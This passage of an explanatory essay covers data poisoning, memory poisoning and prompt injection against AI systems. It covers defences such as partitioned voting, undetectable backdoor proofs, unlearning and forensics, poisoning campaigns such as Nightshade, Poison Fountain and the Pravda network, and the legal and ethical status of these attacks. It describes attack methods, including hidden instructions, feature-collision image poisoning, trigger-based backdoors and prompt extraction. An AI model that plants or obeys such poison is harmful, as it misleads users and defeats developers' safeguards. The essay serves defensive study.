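The buttons also bypass the defence that developers have worked on hardest. They put the request where the user's own words normally go, so even a model that perfectly distinguished its user from a web page would treat the request as the user's. Low success rates for hidden instructions are therefore little evidence that this method would fail. Microsoft notes that memory poisoning can also begin with instructions hidden in a document or web page, and resistance to indirect prompt injection would help in those cases.

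Once stored, the note has an effect that resembles learning, because text the assistant processed earlier changes its later answers even though that text is no longer in the model's input. The customer may have forgotten the button by the time the assistant recommends the company.

But a note is much easier to remove than something a model learned in training. It usually affects only one customer, who can often read and delete it in the assistant's settings. Deleting it may not undo all its effects, though. If the assistant recommended a kettle because of the planted note, and then recorded the purchase as a sign of the customer's taste, the second note would remain. It would also look genuine, because the customer did buy the kettle.

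## What defences guarantee and what evidence remains

A defence can be designed to keep bad data out, limit the effect of whatever gets in, or find it afterwards, and a measure that works well for one of these aims may be nearly useless for another. For example, a customer can delete a planted note, but this won't show how it got there or whether there are others.

Suppose an attacker has 250 poisoned documents in a collection of a billion web pages, and a filter rejects 90% of poisoned documents and 1% of honest ones. That leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The developer also loses ten million honest pages, which may be acceptable. But only about one in 44,000 of the rejected pages is poisoned, so the filter barely helps the developer find the attacker.

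### Checks before and after an update

Attackers can adapt to a filter by posting ten times as many documents, or by testing their text against publicly available filters and rewording it until it passes. A filter also checks a document's content, so it can miss poison that has nothing wrong with its text, such as the truthful review of the one noisy kettle.

For each item, a developer can keep a source record with the web address, the time of collection and the account that posted it. The record can also include a hash that exposes later changes, as it does in some large image collections. If one page is found to be poisoned, these records help the developer find everything else from the same account. But a page that was false from the start will pass every integrity check, because nobody has changed it.

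Limiting each contributor's influence reduces the damage from data that passes these checks. If a shop trains its model on at most five ratings per account, an attacker who needs 250 ratings needs 50 accounts. That makes the attack more expensive, but attackers can buy accounts, and some targeted attacks need only a few records.

Testing each new version before release can stop a bad update even if nobody knows what caused it, but it will almost certainly miss a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know. If a problem appears only after release, the developer can go back to an earlier version. This is quick if the old weights still exist, but the earlier version may be poisoned too, and the system loses what it has since learned from honest users. Retraining on the same data would bring the poison back.

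### Letting 250 models vote

Unlike these measures, a certified defence guarantees that a particular answer is safe, up to a stated amount of poisoned data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training records into separate parts, train one model on each part and combine their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on the record itself, so adding or deleting a record changes only one part and therefore only one model. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned record gives the attacker full control of that model's vote.

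Suppose a marketplace trains 250 models this way, and 140 of them call a listing genuine while 110 call it counterfeit. Each poisoned record can move at most one vote from one side to the other, which reduces the lead by two:

guaranteed number of changes = (140 − 110 − 1) / 2 = 14.5, rounded down to 14

After 14 changes the vote is at worst 126 to 124, and the answer does not change. A fifteenth could produce a tie, and a sixteenth could reverse the result. Each change is one added or deleted record. Altering a record counts as two changes because it deletes the old version and adds a new one, which may fall into a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only seven altered records.

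The single planted listing that fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier would change at most one vote here. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained only on clean data.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 60,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). The last column of the table gives the number of images that can be added or deleted with half of the test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

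| Images | Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | None, as fewer than half of the answers are correct |

Each of the 250 models trained on about 200 photographs and was right only 35% of the time on its own. Using more models makes a larger lead in the vote possible, but on the photographs the individual models became so inaccurate that the guarantee shrank. The defence can also suppress honest data, because if only one honest page describes a rare kettle, only one model learns about it and the others can outvote that model.

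The defence loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the photographs without their labels, and use only the labels from its own part of the data. With this version, 250 models reached 90.33% accuracy and withstood 124 changed labels, close to the maximum possible. A shop that writes its own product pages and takes only star ratings from strangers might be able to use a similar defence.

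### Why large language models don't use it

Language models need enormous amounts of text, and splitting it among many models would leave too little for each. The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion weights. Splitting its training text into 250 parts would leave about a billion tokens in each, enough for a model with 52 million weights at the same ratio of text to weights. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require at least 501 models, and with 501 it would cover only answers on which they all agreed.

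Generating text adds another problem, because each word depends on the words before it. If a poisoned record changes the second word, the models vote on a different sentence from then on. They can vote on one word at a time, but then every model has to choose its word before any can start on the next. If they vote on whole sentences instead, the votes are split among many wordings and the leads become small.

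In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) give what they describe as the first guarantees of this kind for generated text. They fine-tuned 500 versions of a small language model, each on 100 examples, to choose the right software tool for a request. For the typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system choose a particular wrong tool. The system was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running all 500 versions in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

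The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples. All 500 versions started from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor planted in the web text used to train that model could affect every vote.

Voting can still help when an attack is too large for any guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the data in a set of human preferences, then compared one model trained on all of it with a vote among 20 models that each trained on a part. The most successful attack's success rate fell from 48.9% against the single model to 5.7% against the vote.

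### The backdoor that no efficient test finds

A certified defence protects a developer who controls the training, but customers who buy a finished model have to trust whoever trained it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

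In one example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. For a fee, the company changes a few insignificant digits in an applicant's details so that they contain a valid signature, and the model approves the loan. However many applications the bank tries, it would have to forge a signature to find one that triggers this backdoor.

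This construction works for any model, but it assumes that the bank can only submit inputs and see the results. Someone who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. A separate proof covers banks that can inspect everything, including the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of model that begin by computing many random features of the input. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers assume, but have not proved, to be hard.

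Neither proof covers an outsider who only supplies data. A kettle manufacturer that publishes a web page can't choose the random numbers in somebody else's training run or insert a signature check into the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that backdoors planted by poisoning would be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them.

A proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) supports part of that suspicion. It covers an attacker who uses only the labels of training examples to teach a model a secret rule for when to misbehave. If 10,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the attacked model the rule, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can run the same training to get a model that recognises the trigger. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

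Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule depended on one of 16 numbers in the input, the attacked models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised it with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, neither the attacked models nor the defender's models did better than chance.

The result is less useful to a retailer that does not know the trigger is "brimlock". The defender needs the weights and a representative set of inputs with and without the trigger, and the theorem does not show how to get them or how to detect a backdoor. In one experiment, Kaneko generated such examples from the attacked model. This worked for triggers made of up to eight words or strings that had to appear together, but mostly failed for ten. Kaneko also knew the response that the attacker had planted,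 which made the search easier. The theorem does not cover attackers who carefully design the poisoned inputs as well as their labels.

### Removing poison that someone has found

Retraining a large model without the poisoned data is very expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods, called unlearning, that adjust the weights so the model behaves as if it had never trained on that data.

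Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison. The simplest, continuing to train on the clean data, worked fairly well against an attack on general accuracy, raising a poisoned image classifier's score from about 70% to 87%, compared with 89% for retraining. It usually failed against targeted attacks. A standard check for leftover traces also suggested that most of the methods had worked, but a more sensitive check showed that they hadn't.

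Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned data moves a model's weights further than clean data does, and in directions that clean data barely affects, so more training on clean data would do little to move them back. They tested this explanation only on simple models. Their main experiments used an image classifier and a language model with 355 million weights, both small by current standards.

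Later results have not overturned the general finding. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the model's owner had identified the poison. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) examines a common method that reverses training on the poisoned examples, raising the loss instead of lowering it. If a trigger makes a news classifier file every story containing it under sport, this method makes "sport" less likely but raises the probability of other categories, so the trigger may now send every such story to business. A test that checks only whether those stories are still filed under sport would count the removal as a success.

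Chapagain and colleagues' alternative trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. In their experiments, this reduced the changes in answers caused by the trigger, but it requires knowing or reconstructing the trigger, and they say it does not guarantee deletion.

Developers will often find only some of the poison, and then even full retraining can fail. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that the remaining poison will teach the new model the same trigger. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise notes that retraining is not the gold standard in this situation. The 250-document result suggests that if an attacker planted 500 documents and the developer found half of them, the other half could be enough to plant the backdoor again.

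### Which data caused the output

Suppose the shopping assistant has recommended a noisy kettle as the quietest available, and an investigator wants to know why. The investigator may be able to find the cause if it was a fetched page or a stored note. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, distinguishes systems that preserve the link between a source and an answer, as retrieval can, from methods that have to infer the link afterwards.

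If the retailer saved the full context, the investigator can rerun the same model with and without the suspicious page. A model's output is usually partly random, so one run of each isn't enough. If the assistant recommends the kettle in 90 of 100 runs with the page and 5 of 100 without it, the page clearly affected the recommendation.

Locating the exact cause within a page is harder. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) notes that measures that stop the immediate harm often don't show what to remove from the stored collection, and that most tracing methods identify whole passages or larger units. Automatic detection also produces false alarms. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) caught over 90% of poisoned cases with one of its test models, but also flagged just over 10% of clean ones. If one case in a hundred were poisoned, more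 than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Its alarms may be reliable enough for choosing which cases to examine, but not for accusing anyone.

When the cause lies in the training data, the evidence is much weaker. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem". Its method adjusts the model to raise and to lower the probability of a given output, then checks which training examples the model now predicts better or worse.

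Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested how well a model's response can be traced to its source when the correct source is known. They trained nine language models on a collection built around 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, asked the models questions about the articles and tried to identify the article behind each response. Their best method put a correct source among its top ten in 52.2% of cases, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary text search. A real training set may be far larger, with billions of documents. The method also ranks documents by how well they support a response, and a document can support a response without having caused it.

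Tracing may be easier when the output is distinctive and the training set is smaller. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from malicious code that a programming assistant has suggested. A language model describes what makes the code unsafe, a search finds similar files in the fine-tuning data, and the language model judges each one. A typical test had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and the researchers report consistently high accuracy. They assume that the company has kept all its fine-tuning data and that users report incidents honestly. The method finds files with the same unsafe logic, so it could also flag a file by an honest programmer who made the same mistake.

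The direct way to prove that a document caused an output is to retrain the model without it. This test can mislead if the attacker planted more documents than necessary. Removing any one of 500 might change nothing, even though removing all of them would eliminate the backdoor. An investigator would therefore have to test suspicious documents as a group, and each test would require a full training run.

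### What the records can show

Old versions of the model can help show when a fault began. A company that releases a version every five hours produces about 144 in a month. If it has kept them all, and the fault has persisted since it first appeared, an investigator can test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. This finds the first faulty release in at most eight tests. The cause must be something that changed in that release, but it could be the code or the settings rather than the data.

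| Record | What it can help to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The full context of an answer | Which pages and notes the model received | Which of them changed the answer, until someone reruns it |
| A copy of each fetched page, with time and hash | What the page contained at that moment | Who wrote it |
| The history of stored notes | When a note appeared and what the assistant was reading | Whether the page's author intended the note |
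| A snapshot of the training data | Whether the model trained on a document | Whether the document affected the output |
| Old versions of the model | When the fault first appeared | Which change in that release caused it |

Companies may not have these records. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* that machine-learning systems were not built with forensics in mind, and urged researchers to plan for logging, alarms and recovery. Gao and colleagues (2026) still assume that companies do not keep the individual weight updates from training, because storing them takes too much space. Saved conversations can also contain private information, so keeping more of them increases the damage a breach could do.

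To identify the author of a page, an investigator needs the website's account and login records, or the domain's registration and payment details, because even perfect records of the model would not show who wrote it. These details may lead to a stolen account, or to a marketing agency whose client knew little about its methods. If the page has disappeared and nobody kept a copy, the investigator may have nothing to trace.

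The text itself is sometimes evidence of intent. An instruction in white letters on a white page is hard to explain as an accident, and so are hundreds of pages from new accounts that all use the same made-up word. A single false review, however, could be a lie or an honest mistake, and the truthful review of the noisy kettle contains no error. Evidence of the intent behind the kettle review would have to come from elsewhere, such as the receipts for the other nine kettles or a message explaining why the reviewer bought ten.

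## When publishing misleading data counts as an attack

A seller who hides instructions to the shopping assistant in white text is attacking it, unlike a customer who clicks on the wrong star by mistake. Many real cases are harder to classify, so deciding what counts as an attack requires a test. The obvious candidates are whether the publisher intended to alter the system, lacked permission, published false data, or caused harm.

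The technical definition of data poisoning relies on intent alone. That is enough for a developer deciding what to guard against, but calling something an attack also accuses the person who published the data. A usable test should exclude honest mistakes and include misleading data from people who openly say they want to damage AI systems. An attack can be justified, so the test does not need to determine whether the publisher was right, or whether the attack was a crime.

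### Nightshade and Glaze

Some artists alter their pictures before posting them so that image generators learn the wrong thing. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for this and contrasts it with an earlier one, Glaze. Glaze protects a single artist's style from someone who fine-tunes their own copy of a model on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures. Nightshade is meant to damage the base model, which changes the results for everyone who uses it.

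Suppose an artist wants requests for a dog to produce cats. The software takes a real picture of a dog with an accurate caption, has an open model generate a typical cat, and looks for a small alteration δ to the dog picture:

choose δ to minimise the distance between *F*(dog picture + δ) and *F*(cat picture), while keeping the visible change below a limit

A feature collision attack on an image generator uses pictures labeled "dog" that a model represents internally like pictures of cats. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures connects the word "dog" with the features of cats.

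About 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt a subject in Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open model at the time, when researchers updated a copy of it on 100,000 new pictures. About 0.1% of captions in a large public collection mention dogs, so a batch of that size would contain roughly 100 unaltered dog pictures, about as many as the altered ones. When the researchers trained a smaller model from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the unaltered pictures related to the subject as that total grew. If that ratio held for a model trained on 600 million pictures, corrupting "dog" would take at least 12,000 altered pictures. One artist probably can't do that, though a large group might, and rarer subjects need fewer.

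Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled images generated in the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, and poisoning 250 subjects at once degraded images of almost everything.

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release. The researchers tested it only on models they had trained or updated themselves, and there appears to be no public measurement of its effect on a commercial generator. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) cites a study that found that protections of this type give artists a false sense of security, because simple processing such as resizing a picture can defeat them. The artist also has to choose one protection in advance, while the copier can try several ways around it. That evidence concerns style copying, which Glaze tries to prevent, so it does not show whether Nightshade works.

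### Faulty code and a false death

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. AI companies' crawlers that follow the links find an almost endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers write on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Neither the number of participating sites nor any effect on a model is publicly known. The 250-document experiment is a poor guide to the likely effect, because its trigger was absent from honest text, whereas models also learn from a great deal of working code that could offset the faulty code.

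The Reddit group r/poisonai also dates from January 2026. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* puts its membership at 45,000 and describes its aim as feeding absurd claims to AI models to show how readily they repeat them. In June, an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies on June 7. The summary cited an article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" its tool, and corrected the answer.

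The article on WKNA49 may have mattered more than the Reddit posts. One post, quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), describes Vice President Vance as dead, gives his age as 205 and cites medical advice written in red crayon on a colouring sheet. WKNA49 retold the story as a plain news report, citing "sources familiar with the situation" and leaving out the crayon, so the version the search tool found had few signs of being a joke. A screenshot of the false answer shows that the search was "when did trump die of rabies", which already assumed the death. Since the answer cited web pages and DuckDuckGo could fix it quickly, the fault was probably in retrieval and not in any model's weights. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames the tool's poor handling of its sources as well as the campaign.

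### Pages written for machines to cite

Sites promoting political candidates have also appeared in assistants' answers, as the Chinese marketing network's articles about its clients did. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reports for the American broadcaster NPR on sites made to look like local newspapers before the November midterm elections. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate for Congress. When NPR asked ChatGPT about close races, 19 of its answers, about half, cited the network, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products did not promote the sites. NPR could not find out who runs them.

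The best-known case of propaganda is the Pravda network, whose articles turned up in Common Crawl. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as a group of about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Pulse-Z reports that its output rose from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000, while The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Publishing so much for so few readers suggests that the articles are meant for software. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, named the practice "LLM (large language model) grooming".

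In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers:

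| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the false claim | 21 | 5% |
| Cited a Pravda site | 34 | 8% |
| Cited a Pravda site in support of the claim | 4 | 1% |

Almost all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, in reply to narrow questions about details that hardly anyone outside the network had covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites because better sources are lacking, which researchers call a data void. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

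That last step is doubtful, because a propagandist who cannot compete with the major news agencies on a big story can still publish the only page about a small one, and the result would look the same. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that somebody may create a void on purpose, and Lawfare attributes some failures to accidental exposure and others to deliberate grooming.

The two sides are also partly talking about different channels, search and training. NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza (2025), wrote of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", although many accounts of grooming refer to training. Citations come from search, so counting them reveals little about whether the articles changed any model's weights. The articles' presence in Common Crawl does not show that they passed a developer's filters or altered an answer. Testing the same models with search switched off would help separate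 the effects of search from those of training.

Later results suggest that both channels matter. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on newer Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots refuted about three-quarters. AI summaries in search engines did worse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also cites the researcher Morgan Wack, who found that inaccurate answers were more common where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Flooding the web adds questionable sources, so a flooding campaign and a shortage of reliable sources can reinforce each other.

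NPR also describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute the difference to the government's control of the media and found a similar pattern in other countries with little press freedom. If they are right, state media may have influenced models through articles written mainly for people, without trying to groom the models.

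### What each test gets wrong

The table applies each test to the same seven cases. "Permission" here means permission to publish the material where it appeared.

| Case | Intent to alter the system? | No permission? | False data? | Harmful effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist using Nightshade | Yes | No | No | Only in the laboratory |
| Website serving Poison Fountain code | Yes | No | Faulty, not exactly false | Unknown |
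| Reddit group and the rabies story | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, briefly |
| Firm writing to win AI recommendations | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Pravda network | Probably | No | Often | Small in most tests |
| Satirist writing for people | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Honest mistake | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |

The permission test fails here, as it did for dishonest reviews, because everyone in the table is allowed to publish. Even the Reddit group broke no rule, and Reddit told AdNews that it took no action because the group "is clearly satire". If the test is instead permission to influence the model, hardly anyone has it, not even a customer who writes an honest review. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in the EU's AI Act has the same problem.

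A test based on whether the data is false would identify the wrong people as attackers. In 2024 Google's AI advised mixing glue into pizza sauce to hold the cheese in place. Fortune (2024) traced the advice to an apparent joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. The joke was false, but the user can't have been attacking a product that did not exist. The test would also miss the Nightshade picture, which really shows a dog and has an accurate caption. It would miss the Kalamazoo Beacon too if everything printed there about its candidate were true, because what misleads readers is its appearance as an independent newspaper.

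If publishing misleading data counted as an attack only when it caused harm, Poison Fountain would not be an attack until it worked, while the glue joke would become one as soon as somebody followed the advice. The classification would also depend on the victim's precautions. A Beacon article could count as an attack on ChatGPT, which cited the network, but not on Google's products, which avoided it.

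Intent is the best of the four criteria, but it also covers people who publish accurate information. Wack and colleagues found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data, and Alyukov and colleagues want search companies and news organisations to fill data voids in advance. A journalist who writes a fact-check for that purpose intends to change what models say, as does a manufacturer who publishes accurate kettle measurements in a form that assistants can easily read. The American Sunlight Project's definition, quoted in the Daily Declaration (2025), excludes these cases by requiring "malign intent", but applying it still requires deciding which intents are malign.

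A better test is whether the publisher means to change a system's output by passing the material off as something it is not. This covers the Nightshade picture, which passes for an ordinary picture of a dog, the faulty code, which passes for ordinary code, and the Beacon, which passes for a local paper. A marketing agency attacks the system when it poses as an independent reviewer, but a manufacturer that makes its case under its own name does not. The fact-checker disguises nothing, and the glue joke was not meant to influence any system, so neither counts as an attack. The truthful review of the one noisy kettle in ten does count, because it passes for an ordinary customer's experience.

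The Reddit group is the hardest case because its name announces its aim and few people would believe its posts. Reddit's description of the group as satire is fair for human readers, but the audience that matters here is software, and the members wanted it to treat their jokes as fact. A reader comment under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist who got ChatGPT and Gemini to praise the journalist's talent for eating hot dogs. By the same reasoning, that was also an attack, but it was harmless, and the journalist then explained it in public, much as a security tester would.

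Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that the same activity "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. Asking whether the publisher disguised the activity makes the answer depend less on perspective, but it still requires evidence of the publisher's intent.

### Poisoning as protest

Some supporters accept that poisoning is an attack and defend it as a form of protest. An essay in Stuff (2026) compares it to Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a segregated bus, and to workplace sabotage such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. Thomson, a researcher in visual communication, and co-authors suggest seeing it as a solution to an intrusion on artists' and users' "fundamental moral rights". Their case can be set out in four premises:

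1. Companies wrong people by taking their work from the web to train AI without consent.
2. Those people have no other effective way to stop it.
3. They may do as they like with their own pictures and pages.
4. The damage falls on the companies that took the work.

If all of these hold, poisoning looks like a reasonable form of self-defence. Each of them is open to dispute.

Taking public material without asking is not always wrong. Tori Noble argues on Techdirt that automated collection supports journalism, web archives and price comparison, while acknowledging that AI companies' bots can slow websites down or knock them offline. The complaint against AI companies therefore has to be about how they use the material or the load they put on sites, not collection itself. A hidden link meant to trap AI crawlers may also trap a web archive's crawler.

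Shan and colleagues point out that companies can choose to ignore a request not to collect a site's content, that nobody can reliably detect violations, and that the courts are slow. They also note that larger companies have promised to respect such requests and that smaller ones have little incentive to. The premise that protesters have no other remedy is therefore stronger against small developers than against the large companies most protesters have in mind.

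The right to alter one's own work supports the artist's case better than it supports the others. Poison Fountain distributes code that the website owner did not write, and its organisers say they are motivated by the threat machine intelligence poses to humanity, which is unrelated to consent. The Reddit group posted false claims about the deaths of two living people on a platform it did not own.

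The weakest claim is that only the companies suffer. Nightshade is designed to change a model for all its users, and the damage can extend beyond the protester's own subject, as when poisoning "fantasy art" also affected prompts naming the artist Michael Whelan. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the big commercial models are hard to poison because their developers filter the data, and that the more attractive targets are systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often have narrower data and fewer checks. The hotel workers' salt likewise affects guests before it affects the hotel.

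Someone who receives insecure code or bad medical advice from a model poisoned in protest doesn't know that there is a protest. A protester could answer that strikes and boycotts inconvenience the public too, but a passenger can see that the bus has not come and make other arrangements.

Wilkowski doubts that these methods count as resistance, because many of them have little reach and companies keep updating their defences. This objection is in tension with the one about third parties. If developers filter out the faulty code, it harms nobody but also puts no pressure on anyone, and if they miss it, strangers may be harmed. Nightshade partly avoids this problem. Shan and colleagues observe that a developer who detects and discards the altered pictures has stopped training on the artist's work, which is what the artist wanted. The tool can still harm the wrong developer if someone reposts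 a picture on a site that permits collection.

The secrecy also weakens the comparison with Rosa Parks, whose refusal was public. An artist could answer much of this objection by announcing that some pictures in a portfolio are poisoned, without saying which. Careful developers would then avoid the portfolio, and any who took the pictures anyway could hardly claim they were deceived.

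## Whether manipulating a learning system is a computer crime

Publishing disguised text to change what a model does can be an attack without being a crime. Most computer crime laws were written when attacking a computer meant breaking into it, and someone who plants text on their own website does not need to break into one. In the United States, whether this is a crime depends mainly on two offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). One is entering a computer without permission and obtaining information, and the other is damaging a computer. Publishing such text is almost certainly not the first offence but may be the second, though no court appears to have decided the question.

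### Access without authorisation

Section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information. American appeal courts long disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) explains that some courts convicted people who had a valid password but used it for a purpose that an employer's policy or a website's terms did not allow. Others convicted only people who had got round a technical barrier.

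The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) resolved most of this disagreement. Van Buren, a police officer, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, using his own credentials. The court held that this was not an offence under section 1030(a)(2), because he was entitled to look up plates on that computer, whatever his reason. It called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it. In the opinion's example, an employee who is allowed to open Folder Y commits no offence by opening it for a bad reason, but does commit one by obtaining files from Folder X, which they are not allowed to open.

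The court left open in one footnote whether only technical barriers can close a gate, or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. The next footnote compares authorisation to checking a user's credentials, which points towards technical barriers. An analysis in Lawfare notes the tension between the two footnotes. The answer could matter to a customer who posts false ratings of a kettle, because a shop's terms of use normally forbid them.

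The law against unauthorised access matters much less to someone who publishes a misleading page on their own site. The Supreme Court defined access as entering a computer system or part of one, and the publisher doesn't enter the retailer's system, because the retailer's crawler visits the page. The offence also requires obtaining information from the retailer's computers, and the publisher obtains none. This changes if the attacker breaks into somebody else's website to plant the text or posts ratings through stolen accounts, since both involve getting past an access restriction.

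The closest ruling on false feedback concerns votes on YouTube videos. Radian, a maker of firearms and accessories, agreed to pay the video company GY6vids three cents a view for a promotion, but refused to pay the $42,442 bill after the video went viral. GY6vids alleged that Radian organised a flood of "dislikes" in response. Its videos had received fewer than 50,000 dislikes in six years, then nearly 19,000 on one day in February 2018. In *AXTS Inc. v. GY6vids LLC*, a federal district judge in Oregon assumed that all of this was true and still dismissed the CFAA claim, because the videos were public and breaking YouTube's terms did not amount to exceeding authorised access.

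That decision came in 2018, before *Van Buren*, but it fits the gates test well. The court did not address damage, because GY6vids relied on an access offence and did not argue that the votes had damaged YouTube's data. The judge did allow a separate claim for intentional interference with GY6vids' business relationships to go ahead, so organised false feedback can lead to a lawsuit even if it is not hacking.

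A company may be able to withdraw a particular person's permission to use its system. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the company Power Ventures was liable under the CFAA for continuing to have messages sent on Facebook after a letter told it to stop. A retailer could send a similar letter to a seller who keeps posting false reviews, but could not use one to close the seller's own website.

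### Whether hidden instructions pass a gate

Prompt injection looks more like a break-in because the attacker tries to make a system do something its developers meant to prevent. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), Kilovaty argues that a user who words a prompt to get around a chatbot's content restrictions has bypassed a barrier made of code. He compares this to SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal. In *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), Kilovaty adds that prosecutors should pursue only serious cases.

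*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls this "a stretch", since the user has only asked a question that the model answered, without getting round a code restriction or faking a password. This seems the better view of most content restrictions. A refusal is often just a tendency acquired in training, and a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Kilovaty acknowledges the difficulty, citing Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump".

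In the 2024 draft *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar ask what would count as separate areas of a language model. If the box where users type is one area and the developer's confidential instructions are another, a prompt that extracts those instructions might count as entering an area closed to the user. But if access means entry, the user is more like a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. They find support for both readings in *Van Buren* and conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

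Indirect prompt injection raises a further problem because the attacker never uses the system. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in a Cornell student policy journal, argues that this leaves a gap in the law. The attacker writes only in their own content, and the agent reads it and then opens files with valid credentials. On this view, nobody has exceeded their authorised access, because the attacker and the agent each had permission for the access they used.

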